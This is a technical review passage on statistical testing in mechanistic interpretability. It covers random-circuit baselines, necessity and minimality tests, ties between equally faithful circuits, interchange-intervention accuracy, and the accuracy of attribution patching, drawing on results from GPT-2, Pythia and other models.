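Beating random circuits that contain 90% of the network is limited evidence for a circuit, because even a random circuit that large can lack edges the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, the random circuit includes all 50 only 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore compare how often random circuits match a published circuit's faithfulness with how often they contain the whole published circuit. If the published circuit is exactly what the task needs, the two rates should be about equal. By this standard, the induction circuit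 came closer to the ideal than the docstring circuit, although their sufficiency results looked similar.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) for circuits found by their own automated method. They describe these circuits as 80% more faithful than random circuits of up to 60% of the network's size. This could mean that their circuits were more faithful than 80% of the random ones, which falls short of the 90% that Shi and colleagues required, or that their fidelity was 80% higher, which doesn't give a percentile.

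### Removing the circuit

A circuit can reproduce the network's behaviour without being necessary for it, because other components may do the same job. Shi and colleagues tested for necessity by ablating the circuit and running the rest of the network. A circuit passes their partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. They again judged this using 100 random circuits and the binomial test.

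All four circuits from trained networks passed when the random circuits came only from edges outside the published circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could include any edges. The second comparison is harder because a random circuit may contain some of the published circuit's edges, and removing one essential edge can do as much damage as removing the whole circuit.

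The results became misleading when the random circuits grew larger. With resampling, removing the published circuit for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks did more damage than removing the whole network. This did not happen with zero ablation, where the published circuit's relative effect shrank steadily as the random circuits grew.

A likely explanation is that resampling every activation leaves the network working normally, but on a different prompt. Suppose the full network favours "Mary" over "John" by a logit difference of 3. If every activation comes from a prompt with three other names, the network favours neither, so the logit difference is about 0 and the squared error is about 9. If only the circuit's activations come from that prompt, the rest of the network still processes the original names and might favour "John" by 1. The squared error is then 16, so removing only the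 circuit appears worse than removing the whole network. Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect of removal can't establish a circuit's quality by itself. Reporting the logit differences alongside the errors would at least make this problem visible.

The size of the effect matters too, and when it is very large, a p-value adds little. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing GPT-2's circuit for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, left a faithfulness of 0.014, while removing alternative sets of edges left 0.71 and 0.76. In Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 0.031 for the circuit and 0.74 and 0.76 for the alternatives.

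### Equivalence, independence and minimality

The three stricter tests check whether a circuit has properties that an ideal circuit would have. Each test's null hypothesis is that the circuit has the property, so the circuit passes when the test doesn't reject the null. (The caption of the paper's main results table appears to contradict this, but the text is clear.) A flawed circuit can therefore easily pass a test that has little power, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

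The equivalence test counts how often the circuit gets a higher task score than the full network. If the two are equivalent, the circuit should score higher on about half the inputs, and the null hypothesis is that it does so on between 40% and 60% of them. The induction circuit scored higher on only 3% of inputs, the greater-than circuit on 7%, the docstring circuit on 10% and the indirect-object circuit on 24%, so all four failed. The Tracr circuits perform identically to their networks by design, so Shi and colleagues counted them as passing without running the test.

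This test ignores how large the differences are. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the network on every prompt fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes. The test therefore complements an average error but can't replace it.

The independence test is applied to the part of the network that remains after removing the circuit. If the circuit is solely responsible for the network's performance on the task, the remainder's scores should be unrelated to the full network's scores on the same prompts. Shi and colleagues measured this relation with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect nonlinear dependence, and shuffled the full network's scores among the prompts to get a null distribution. The induction circuit passed with p = 0.669, while the indirect-object and docstring circuits failed with p = 0.01.

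The greater-than circuit failed with a reported p-value of 0.000, which may be an exact zero because the paper's algorithm omits the added ones from the p-value formula. Low power may partly explain the induction result, since the dataset contained only 40 sequences. A circuit could also fail this test even if the rest of the network contributes nothing specific to the task, because the scores will be related if certain names are easier for any part of the network to predict.

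Minimality means the circuit has no unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues measured how much removing each edge changed the circuit's score. To find out how large a change an unnecessary edge would cause, they added a random path to the circuit and removed one of the new edges. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for each of the others. An edge counts as unnecessary if the test rejects the hypothesis that its effect exceeds more than 90% of these random effects, after a correction for the number of edges. The circuit fails if it has at least one unnecessary edge.

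| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | Docstring | Indirect object | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Pass (disputed) | Fail | Fail |
| Partial necessity, against edges outside the circuit | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, against any edges | – | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
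| Sufficiency: size of random circuits beaten | – | 30% | 30% | 90% | 90% |

The paper is inconsistent about the docstring circuit. The main text lists it as minimal, but an appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as minimal and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stand out from the random ones.

Failing the minimality test on one edge wouldn't be serious, so Shi and colleagues also measured how many edges they could remove, starting with those that had the smallest effects. The greater-than circuit kept the same faithfulness after losing about 50% of its edges, and the indirect-object circuit could lose about 20%. In the indirect-object circuit, faithfulness went up and down as they removed more edges, which they attribute to components that work against the right answer. Removing many edges together is a useful check because, if two edges can compensate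 for each other, each can seem unnecessary while the other remains.

The Tracr results show that a circuit can pass all three strict tests, at least when someone has built the network around it. The circuits in trained networks pass the random comparisons but fail the strict tests. These results are consistent because the circuits contain much of what matters for the task, but leave out some of it and include edges that the task doesn't need.

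### When every circuit beats every random one

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets containing the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. They found the circuits with ACDC, an automated method that goes through a network's edges and removes each one whose ablation barely changes the output. They ran it on five Pythia models, with words from four frequency ranges and a mixed set, using three samples of prompts for each combination.

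The usual formula gives each comparison the minimum p-value, 1/101. This is good evidence that ACDC finds better edges than a random draw. But the p-values can't be used to rank the circuits, because a circuit that recovers 75% of the network's accuracy gets the same p-value as one that recovers 99%. More draws would lower the p-values without making the comparison harder to pass.

The random sets were also a very weak baseline. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew edges uniformly from the whole network and didn't require them to connect. In the largest model, the circuits kept an average of 2.8% of the edges. Copying a repeated sequence typically involves a head that attends to the previous token and passes information to an induction head, which then affects the output. That takes at least three edges, counting the one from the input. If each edge has a 2.8% chance of being in the random set,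 all three edges of a particular path will be included in about one in 45,000 draws. The network has other such paths, but most random sets probably did little better than ablating everything.

Another of their experiments supports this. They took the edges that ACDC had selected for all five word sets and added some that it had selected for only one. This raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 to 3 points.

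Random sets aren't always this easy to beat. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) looks for components that respond to how story-like a text is, then tests whether ablating them worsens the model's predictions mainly on story-like texts. For 2,534 neurons in GPT-2, the correlation between story-likeness and the increase in prediction loss was 0.84, compared with −0.04 for random sets of the same size. For two attention heads in the same model, it was −0.01, compared with 0.06 for random heads. The heads' activity had correlated with story-likeness, but the comparison with random heads showed that this was weak evidence of their relevance. With only ten random sets, however, a rank-based p-value couldn't have been lower than 1/11, or about 0.09.

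Researchers can make random circuits harder to beat by matching them to the circuit in more than size. Shi and colleagues required connected paths, which rules out sets of edges that can't transmit anything. Drawing edges from the same layers as the circuit, or between components with similarly large activations, rules out other trivial differences. To test how well fidelity ranks circuits, Geng and colleagues used an even closer comparison, keeping most of the circuit and swapping a few of its parts. Each added constraint narrows what beating the random circuits shows. For example, beating circuits from the same layers shows that the method chose well within those layers, but not that it chose the right layers.

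### Why a searched null is harder to beat

A discovery method picks its circuit from an enormous number of candidates, whereas a random circuit, even a well-matched one, is a single draw. Suppose that random circuits have independent, normally distributed fidelities with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 100 would score about 0.13 on average, the best of 1,000 about 0.16 and the best of a million about 0.24. A circuit with a fidelity of 0.2 would therefore probably beat all of 100 random circuits, but a blind search through a million candidates would probably find a better one. Real discovery methods guide their search with gradients or the measured effects of ablation, so they should find circuits with higher fidelity from fewer candidates.

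Scoring circuits on new prompts removes part of this advantage. If a circuit scored well by luck on the prompts used for discovery, it will do worse on others. But a search can also find edges that reproduce the output even on new prompts, for reasons unrelated to the claimed mechanism. Rerunning the discovery method where the mechanism is absent would show how well a circuit can score for such reasons.

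A circuit's fidelity can be compared with that of other circuits found by searching the same trained network. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested circuits on versions of the indirect-object task other than the one used to find them. In GPT-2, a circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts had a fidelity of 0.07 on that kind of prompt. Circuits found on the "filler" and "letter" versions scored 0.33 and 0.42 on the same two-person prompts. All three circuits were found with the same method and had the same number of edges. The first circuit therefore scored lower on its own task than the other two did, which a comparison with random edges could easily miss. The tasks are closely related and may share a mechanism, so these circuits aren't true nulls. Circuits found for an unrelated task would better test whether a circuit is specific to its task.

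Shuffling the right answers works for probes but doesn't work well for circuits. ACDC, as Bayat Makou and colleagues used it, compares output distributions by KL divergence and never uses the right answers. Shuffling them would leave the circuit and its score unchanged, so every null score would equal the observed one and p would be 1. A logit difference does use the right answers, but randomly swapping which name counts as right makes the full network's preferences cancel out. Its average logit difference then falls to about zero, which makes normalised fidelity meaningless.

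Another obstacle to searched nulls is the time they take. Scoring a random circuit only requires running the network, and Shi and colleagues say their software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one GPU. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their whole extraction procedure, so repeating it on 20 null networks would take nearly 15,000. The method of Hsu and colleagues would make searched nulls much faster to produce, because it calculates how much each component contributes to the others instead of ablating them one by one. They say this cuts discovery from hours to seconds. Circuits that people worked out by hand have no procedure to rerun, and it would be impractical to have a research team spend months analysing 20 random networks.

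### What goes wrong on a randomised network

The obvious null for a claim about what a network learned is the same architecture with random weights. The usual fidelity scores work poorly on such networks, though the support given below is a calculation, not an experiment. Exhaustive searches have found circuits in very small random networks, but there don't seem to be any published measurements of circuit fidelity in randomised language models.

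The denominator of normalised fidelity is close to zero in a random network. If the full network's logit difference is 0.02, the empty circuit's 0.01 and a discovered circuit's 0.05, then

f = (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.02 − 0.01) = 4.

If the full and empty scores were swapped, the same circuit would have an f of −3. Such scores reflect tiny random variations in the weights. If the numerator and denominator were independent normal variables with a mean of zero, f would follow a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean or standard deviation. The effect size z would then be meaningless, and using more null networks wouldn't make it more stable.

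The result of the test would also depend on whether T is f itself or −|1 − f|, an apparently minor choice. If T is f, a trained circuit with f = 0.86 may fail because null circuits that score 4 rank above it. If T is −|1 − f|, a null score of 4 becomes −3, while the trained circuit gets −0.14 and ranks above nearly every null. It would rank this high because the null networks have small denominators, regardless of how well their circuits reproduce their outputs.

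KL divergence has the opposite problem. Ablation tends to change an untrained network's output very little, and when the changes in the logits are small, KL is approximately half their variance. If ablating nearly all of the network changes the logits by a standard deviation of 0.05, KL is about 0.001. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in trained networks had KL values between 0.21 and 0.71. Even the best of them would have a KL over 100 times higher than null circuits from such an untrained network, and would get a p-value of 1.

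The discovery method may also fail on a random network. ACDC removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold, and Bayat Makou and colleagues used thresholds between about 0.00025 and 0.0016. If removing every edge in a random network changes the output by only 0.001, ACDC might well remove nearly all of them and return an almost empty circuit with an excellent score. Researchers would have to fix the number of edges instead of the threshold, so that the null circuits are as large as the observed one.

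The closest published experiment concerns features rather than circuits. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for individual dimensions of a network's activations that respond to recognisable groups of words, then repeats the search on randomly initialised models. The average score was 0.80 for the trained Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 for its random copy. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 0.84 and 0.68, and 11 of 175 features in the random copy passed the threshold of 0.75. A second search, without predefined targets, found one feature in random Mistral, for a meaningless group of words that included "widely", "itched" and "installed".

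This comparison works because the score is a version of AUROC, which has a chance level of 0.5 in any network. The random copies scored above 0.5 because similar words have similar embeddings, which remain similar after passing through random layers. The experiment used only one random copy of each model, so it shows the size of the gap but provides no null distribution.

### Better statistics and better null models

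One remedy is a fidelity score whose scale stays the same in a random network. Researchers could count how often a circuit and its own full network give the higher logit to the same name, or correlate their logit differences across prompts. Neither score divides by the network's average performance, and neither improves just because the outputs are nearly uniform. But a random network may still give certain names higher logits on every prompt, and that bias could remain after almost any ablation, so researchers should also report the empty circuit's score. Both scores also support a narrower claim, since a circuit can match the sign or pattern of the network's logit differences but get their size wrong.

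The alternative is to use null networks with less uniform outputs, such as a network trained on shuffled answers. This network can memorise the answers to its training prompts, so it has a clear preference on those prompts and normalised fidelity is well defined. Comparing circuits on training prompts would then show whether the method finds circuits that are as good for memorised answers as for a learned rule. But each null network requires another training run, which is feasible for a two-layer transformer but not for most language models.

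Researchers could also restrict the comparison to networks that perform the task about as well as the real one. This solves the problem with the denominator, but a network that reliably prefers "Mary" must compute that preference somehow, so the mechanism is no longer absent. A better score than these networks get could show that a circuit is unusually complete for its size, but not that the method would have found nothing in a network without the mechanism.

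Partly trained checkpoints take little compute to obtain if the developer has published them. An early checkpoint may have learned which words are common without having learned to identify indirect objects. Its outputs would no longer be nearly uniform, so KL would be more useful. Normalised fidelity would still have a denominator near zero until the network could do the task. P-values from checkpoints have no general guarantee either, so checkpoints are better suited to showing how fidelity changes as the network learns.

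Randomising one block of layers is probably the most practical for a large model. The rest of the network keeps its trained weights, so the network's outputs should still vary with the input, and researchers can draw as many independent versions of the block as they need. For the indirect-object task, they might randomise the layers that contain the S-inhibition heads, rerun the discovery method and compare the resulting circuits. A significant result would show that fidelity depends on what those layers learned in training. Before using normalised fidelity, they should check how much of the task effect remains. The score is still usable if the logit difference falls from 3.0 to 2.0, but if it falls to 0.02, dividing by it is as unstable as in a fully random network.

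## Can different circuits pass the same test?

A circuit can fit a network better than every null circuit and still be only one of several that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues show this on a network small enough to work through by hand.

### Two pathways that do the same job

The network's input X is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X. The output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X. The candidate circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To score a circuit, we set every component outside it to 0 and measure how often the circuit's output differs from the full network's.

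For {A}, this means setting B to 0. The output is then A, which equals X, so the error is 0. By symmetry, the error for {B} is also 0. The circuit {A, B} leaves nothing to ablate, so its error is 0 too. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1, so its error is p.

Three circuits, {A}, {B} and {A, B}, therefore tie with perfect fidelity. But {A} implies that component B is irrelevant, while {B} implies that component A is irrelevant. Preferring smaller circuits rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. No other reasonable preference can break this tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

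To break the tie, we can ask what happens when someone sets A or B to a particular value. A circuit predicts that changing a component outside it has no effect. The errors are:

| Intervention | Network's output | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | p |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − p | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | p | 0 | 0 | p |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 − p | 0 | 0 | 1 |
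| Set B to 0 | X | 0 | p | 0 | p |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | (2 + 3p)/5 |

Only {A, B} gets everything right. {A} makes two kinds of mistake. If we set B to 1, {A} still predicts X, but the network outputs 1. If we set A to 0, {A} predicts 0, but B keeps the output equal to X. So someone who trusted {A} and disabled A to stop the behaviour would see no change. Researchers have observed this kind of compensation in language models and call it the hydra effect.

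The tie also depends on using zero ablation. Suppose we instead replace each component outside the circuit with its value on another, randomly chosen input. {A} then wrongly outputs 1 whenever X is 0 and the other input is 1, so its error is p(1 − p). {A, B} is now the only circuit with no error. Resampling breaks the tie because it sometimes sets B to 1, which zero ablation never does.

A test statistic based on many interventions can therefore separate circuits that output fidelity can't separate. Méloux and colleagues show that if at least one candidate is exactly right about every intervention, adding interventions can only shrink the set of perfect candidates. But more interventions take more computation, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which ones will separate the candidates.

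More interventions also can't replace a preference for small circuits. In this example, {A, B} is the whole network, so it always predicts the network's behaviour perfectly. If we added a component C that had no effect on the output, {A, B} and {A, B, C} would tie under every intervention, and preferring the smaller circuit would correctly lead us to {A, B}. When we had only looked at outputs, the same preference would have led us to wrongly eliminate {A, B}. It therefore makes sense to apply it after interventions have ruled out incomplete circuits.

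### Counting every explanation

The two-pathway network has a tie by design, but trained networks have ties too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) searched small networks exhaustively. In one that had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, 85 circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. The paper also started from algorithms that compute XOR and looked for parts of the network that could correspond to each step, which gave 159 perfect mappings.

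The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. The problem also appeared in a network trained on images of handwritten digits, a more realistic task than XOR, which has only four combinations of inputs.

The paper gives much less evidence on random networks. It mentions them in one sentence of an appendix, without counts, and covers only those that happen to compute a logic gate. A circuit that reproduces such a network's output may describe it correctly even though the network never learned anything, so the finding doesn't show that circuit discovery finds mechanisms where none exist.

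### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is a test statistic built on interventions. The explanation it scores consists of an algorithm and an alignment, which specifies the part of the network that holds each of the algorithm's variables. Each experiment has four steps:

1. Run the network on a source input and record the activations that supposedly hold a variable.
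2. Run it on a base input, but swap in the recorded activations.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give the variable the value it has on the source input.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm produce the same output.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of experiments in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction after a swap. For indirect objects, the algorithm's variable might record whether the giver is the first or second name in the sentence. In the example about Mary and John at the store, the giver, John, is the second name. If we swap in activations from a sentence where the giver is the first name, the algorithm predicts that the answer will change from "Mary" to "John".

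In the two-pathway example, we can treat each circuit as a small algorithm. Suppose X is equally often 0 and 1. Four combinations of base and source input, with either A or B swapped, give eight equally likely experiments. {A, B} predicts all eight outcomes, {A} and {B} predict six each, and the empty circuit predicts two. {A, B} therefore has the highest IIA, at 100%, compared with 75% for {A} and {B}.

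A wrong explanation can score 75% here because in half the experiments the base and source inputs are the same, so the swap does nothing. If we count only the experiments in which the inputs differ, {A} and {B} each score 50%. The score therefore depends heavily on how the researcher chooses the input pairs.

### Flexible alignments

The variables of an algorithm usually don't correspond to individual neurons, so distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns the alignment. It transforms a layer's activations with a reversible function, swaps some of the transformed values and reverses the transformation. It trains the function so that the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's. The original version only allows linear functions that rotate or reflect the activation space.

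Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment function can be arbitrarily complicated, a perfect alignment exists between almost any network and any algorithm for the same task. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that its activations at every layer still distinguish all inputs, and that at every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output. A complicated enough alignment function can in effect do the task itself, by identifying the input from the activations, working out what the algorithm would answer after values from another input are swapped in, and choosing activations that make the network give that answer.

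Such functions can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used an invertible neural network as the alignment and tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. On the indirect-object task, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. It was also high for the two smallest models after training, although they never learned the task. In a simpler experiment, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to detect when the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. The most complex alignment scored over 80% on randomly initialised versions of this network.

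This is a serious objection to using a high IIA as evidence by itself. A comparison with null networks would reveal the problem, but if random networks already score 100% with the same kind of alignment, the comparison couldn't detect a real mechanism either.

### Restricting the alignment

One response is to allow only linear alignments, which Sutter and colleagues consider reasonable if there is good reason to believe that the network encodes the variable linearly. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear alignments rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear alignment scored close to 100% from the start. Allowing only linear alignments would therefore help the test distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't. But a network may encode some variables nonlinearly, and a linear alignment would miss them. Sutter and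 colleagues say that their results incline them to favour the linear view, but that they can't formally justify it.

Another check is whether the alignment works on new data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA was low. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that a perfect alignment exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Holding out names is easy and makes it harder for an alignment to score well by memorising them. However, the high scores on random networks were also on held-out examples, so ordinary held-out data isn't enough.

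Even linear alignments can exaggerate what a network does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examine why swapping a learned part of a layer's activations often changes the output more than swapping all of them. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of swapping everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if we split the activations into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up approximately to the effect of swapping the whole. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

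In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B has to judge a film review. Swapping the whole final state changes the output by exactly as much as replacing the review, but swapping only the direction that DAS learned changes it three times as much. The rest of the state must then contribute about −2 times the full effect. DAS finds such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they trained it to match the full effect instead, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

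They recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. This is useful alongside a null distribution because DAS sometimes reported an effect where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. IIA can hide the problem because it only records which answer is most likely. If swapping the whole state already changes the answer, a learned direction with three times the effect gets the same score.

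Researchers still disagree about what these excesses mean. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that one learned direction worked by activating a pathway that is normally dormant, but Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a larger effect isn't by itself evidence of a better explanation, though they don't settle that case.

### What a finite number of experiments can establish

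How many experiments does it take to rule out a rival explanation? He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, answer this with a quantity they call the information distance, D*. It measures how much evidence an average experiment provides against the closest network for which the claim would be false. A method that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually, and that confirms false claims with probability at most α, needs on average at least

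ln(1/α) / D*

experiments. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, that is about 300. If D* = 0, no number of experiments is enough.

The two-pathway network illustrates both extremes. Suppose the claim is that B contributes to the output, and the rival is a network whose output is A. The two networks give the same output for every input, so D* is 0 for experiments that only observe outputs. But if we set A to 0 when X is 1, the original network outputs 1 and the rival outputs 0, so a single experiment is enough to distinguish them.

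He et al. also found that networks with the same behaviour can need circuits of different sizes. They trained 30 recurrent networks to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. For each network, they looked for the smallest set of hidden units that controlled the answer more than 90% of the time when their activations were swapped. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while five models with the same architecture but different random seeds needed two.

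The claim that some set of at most three heads is enough remains true even if several such sets exist. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims, mostly about circuits, and 89% took about as many experiments as they had predicted. Halving the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of experiments needed.

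The size of the smallest circuit still depends on the intervention. In the two-pathway example, {A} is sufficient if we set B to 0. But if we swap in A's value from another input and leave B unchanged, the output follows that input only 75% of the time, so at a threshold of 90% the smallest sufficient set is {A, B}.

### Three responses to a tie

Researchers disagree about what to do when several circuits fit. Méloux et al. argue in a position paper that a method should report all of them. In the two-pathway example, a researcher would report that either pathway is sufficient instead of arbitrarily naming one. This summarises the evidence most honestly, and anyone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know about every pathway that can produce it. But the full set is usually impossible to compute. GPT-2 small has 2¹⁴⁴ possible sets of attention heads, and He et al. could only test every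 subset of the 14 most influential heads. Even a complete list of 85 circuits for XOR wouldn't obviously help anyone understand the network.

Others would choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several theories fit the data. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi have developed such criteria for interpretability. Méloux and colleagues partly agree, but note that many incompatible circuits can remain after selecting for both fidelity and small size.

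The remaining option is to describe the mechanism more coarsely, so that circuits with different components can count as the same explanation. The best evidence for this comes from the 75 sequence-copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues. The circuits differed between common and rare words, but edges that ACDC had selected for only one frequency range also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most ranges achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same range also produced different circuits, so much of the variation came from the discovery method, though some could still reflect different mechanisms for common and rare words.

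A negative result like this could mean the tests were too weak to detect a difference. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Direct ablation had confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. For the copying task, the tests had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They could still have missed differences in how individual features or token positions work.

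Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This works if the circuits share a core, but not if they are true alternatives. In the two-pathway network, a method that looks for small circuits might return {A} in half the runs and {B} in the other half. These circuits have nothing in common, so chance would decide which one appears in most runs. It is therefore important to test the shared core separately, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

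In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm without specifying what it is. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the mechanism. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is 1 if there is no difference on average and 0 if each model always resembles its own variants more.

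One test of the method used networks built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the method could detect similarities between algorithms that weren't identical. On the indirect-object task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

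However, to use the method we must know which components we can safely alter, so we must already have a good circuit. Someone who had settled on {A} as the circuit in the two-pathway network would consider B safe to alter. Setting B to 1 would then produce a "variant" that always outputs 1 instead of computing the original function.

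## How is the agreement between attribution scores and intervention effects measured?

A circuit either includes a component or leaves it out, whereas an attribution method gives every component or input feature a number. To check these numbers, researchers take three steps:

1. Compute an attribution score sᵢ for each of n features or components.
2. Alter each one in turn, leave the others alone, and record the intervention effect eᵢ.
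3. Compute the correlation between the two lists. This is the test statistic T.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so each prompt gives 144 attribution scores and 144 intervention effects. Measuring each effect takes a separate run of the network, and once researchers have measured them all, they no longer need the scores. They therefore tend to compare scores with effects on a small model or a sample of components, to find out whether they can trust the scores elsewhere.

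### Attribution patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on another prompt, which is the kind of ablation called resampling above. Its effect is

e = M(a′) − M(a),

where M is an output such as the logit difference, a is the activation on the original prompt and a′ is the activation on the other one. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates this effect as

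s = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a),

where ∇M(a) is the gradient, or how fast M changes as each entry of a changes. If an activation goes from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.4, the score is 1.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for every component in the network.

The estimate is exact if M follows a straight line between a and a′. Otherwise, with δ = a′ − a, the error is

e − s = ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder,

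where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how M curves.

The simplest failure is saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input grows and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is 0, so the score is 0, although setting the input to 0 would remove the entire output. KL divergence causes a similar problem for every component at once. Before any intervention, the divergence from the network's own output is 0, its minimum, so all the gradients are 0. Syed, Rager and Conmy avoided this in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) by using measures such as the logit difference.

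Curvature can also make a score too high or too low. Syed, Rager and Conmy took a connection with an unusually high score and gradually moved its activation from the original value to the new one. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so a straight-line estimate from the starting point overestimated the total change.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of this error comes from the layers after the component rather than from the component's own activation function. Across three model families, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). They add the correction ½ δᵀHδ to the score, which takes one more backward pass. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2, this reduced the average error on the five most important components from 18.1% to 12.0% of the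 range of true effects. Splitting the change in activation into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.0%. In Pythia-410M, the change was too large for a single correction, which raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%.

### Five measures of agreement

The most common measure is Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(eᵢ − ē) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² Σ(eᵢ − ē)²),

where s̄ and ē are the means. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the scores and effects. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that the scores put in the right order minus the share that they put in the wrong order. Top-k overlap is the share of the k largest effects that are also among the k highest scores. Mean absolute error is the average of |sᵢ − eᵢ|.

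Suppose five components have effects of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 5.0. Here is how three sets of scores for them compare:

| Scores | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Top-2 overlap | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 4.0 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.2 | 50% | 0.36 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 10.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.20 |

The scores in the top row rank the four small effects in reverse order. Pearson's correlation is still 0.99, because the fifth component contributes 11.4 of the 14.2 in the numerator. Without that component, r would be −1. A Pearson correlation of 0.99 may therefore mean only that the method found one very important component. That could be all a researcher wants to know, but it doesn't support a claim about the other components.

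In the middle row, the scores and effects have the same order, but the largest effect is ten times its score. Spearman and Kendall correlations can't detect this. In the bottom row, every score is twice the true effect, and only the absolute error detects the discrepancy.

Rank correlations have the opposite weakness to Pearson's, because they give negligible components as much weight as important ones. Suppose 120 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads have almost no effect. Then 7,140 of the 10,296 pairs of heads compare two negligible heads. A method that ordered those pairs at random and got every other pair right would have a τ of only about 0.31, even though it misordered only negligible heads.

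Rank correlation can also be good when the scores of the most important components have large errors. Zhang and Wang report values of τ between 0.35 and 0.72 for attribution patching. The highest was for factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, where the average error on the five most important components was 52% of the range of effects. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its score, which was too low by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who kept the 20 highest-scoring heads would have missed this head, but moving one head by 20 places changes τ by only about 0.004.

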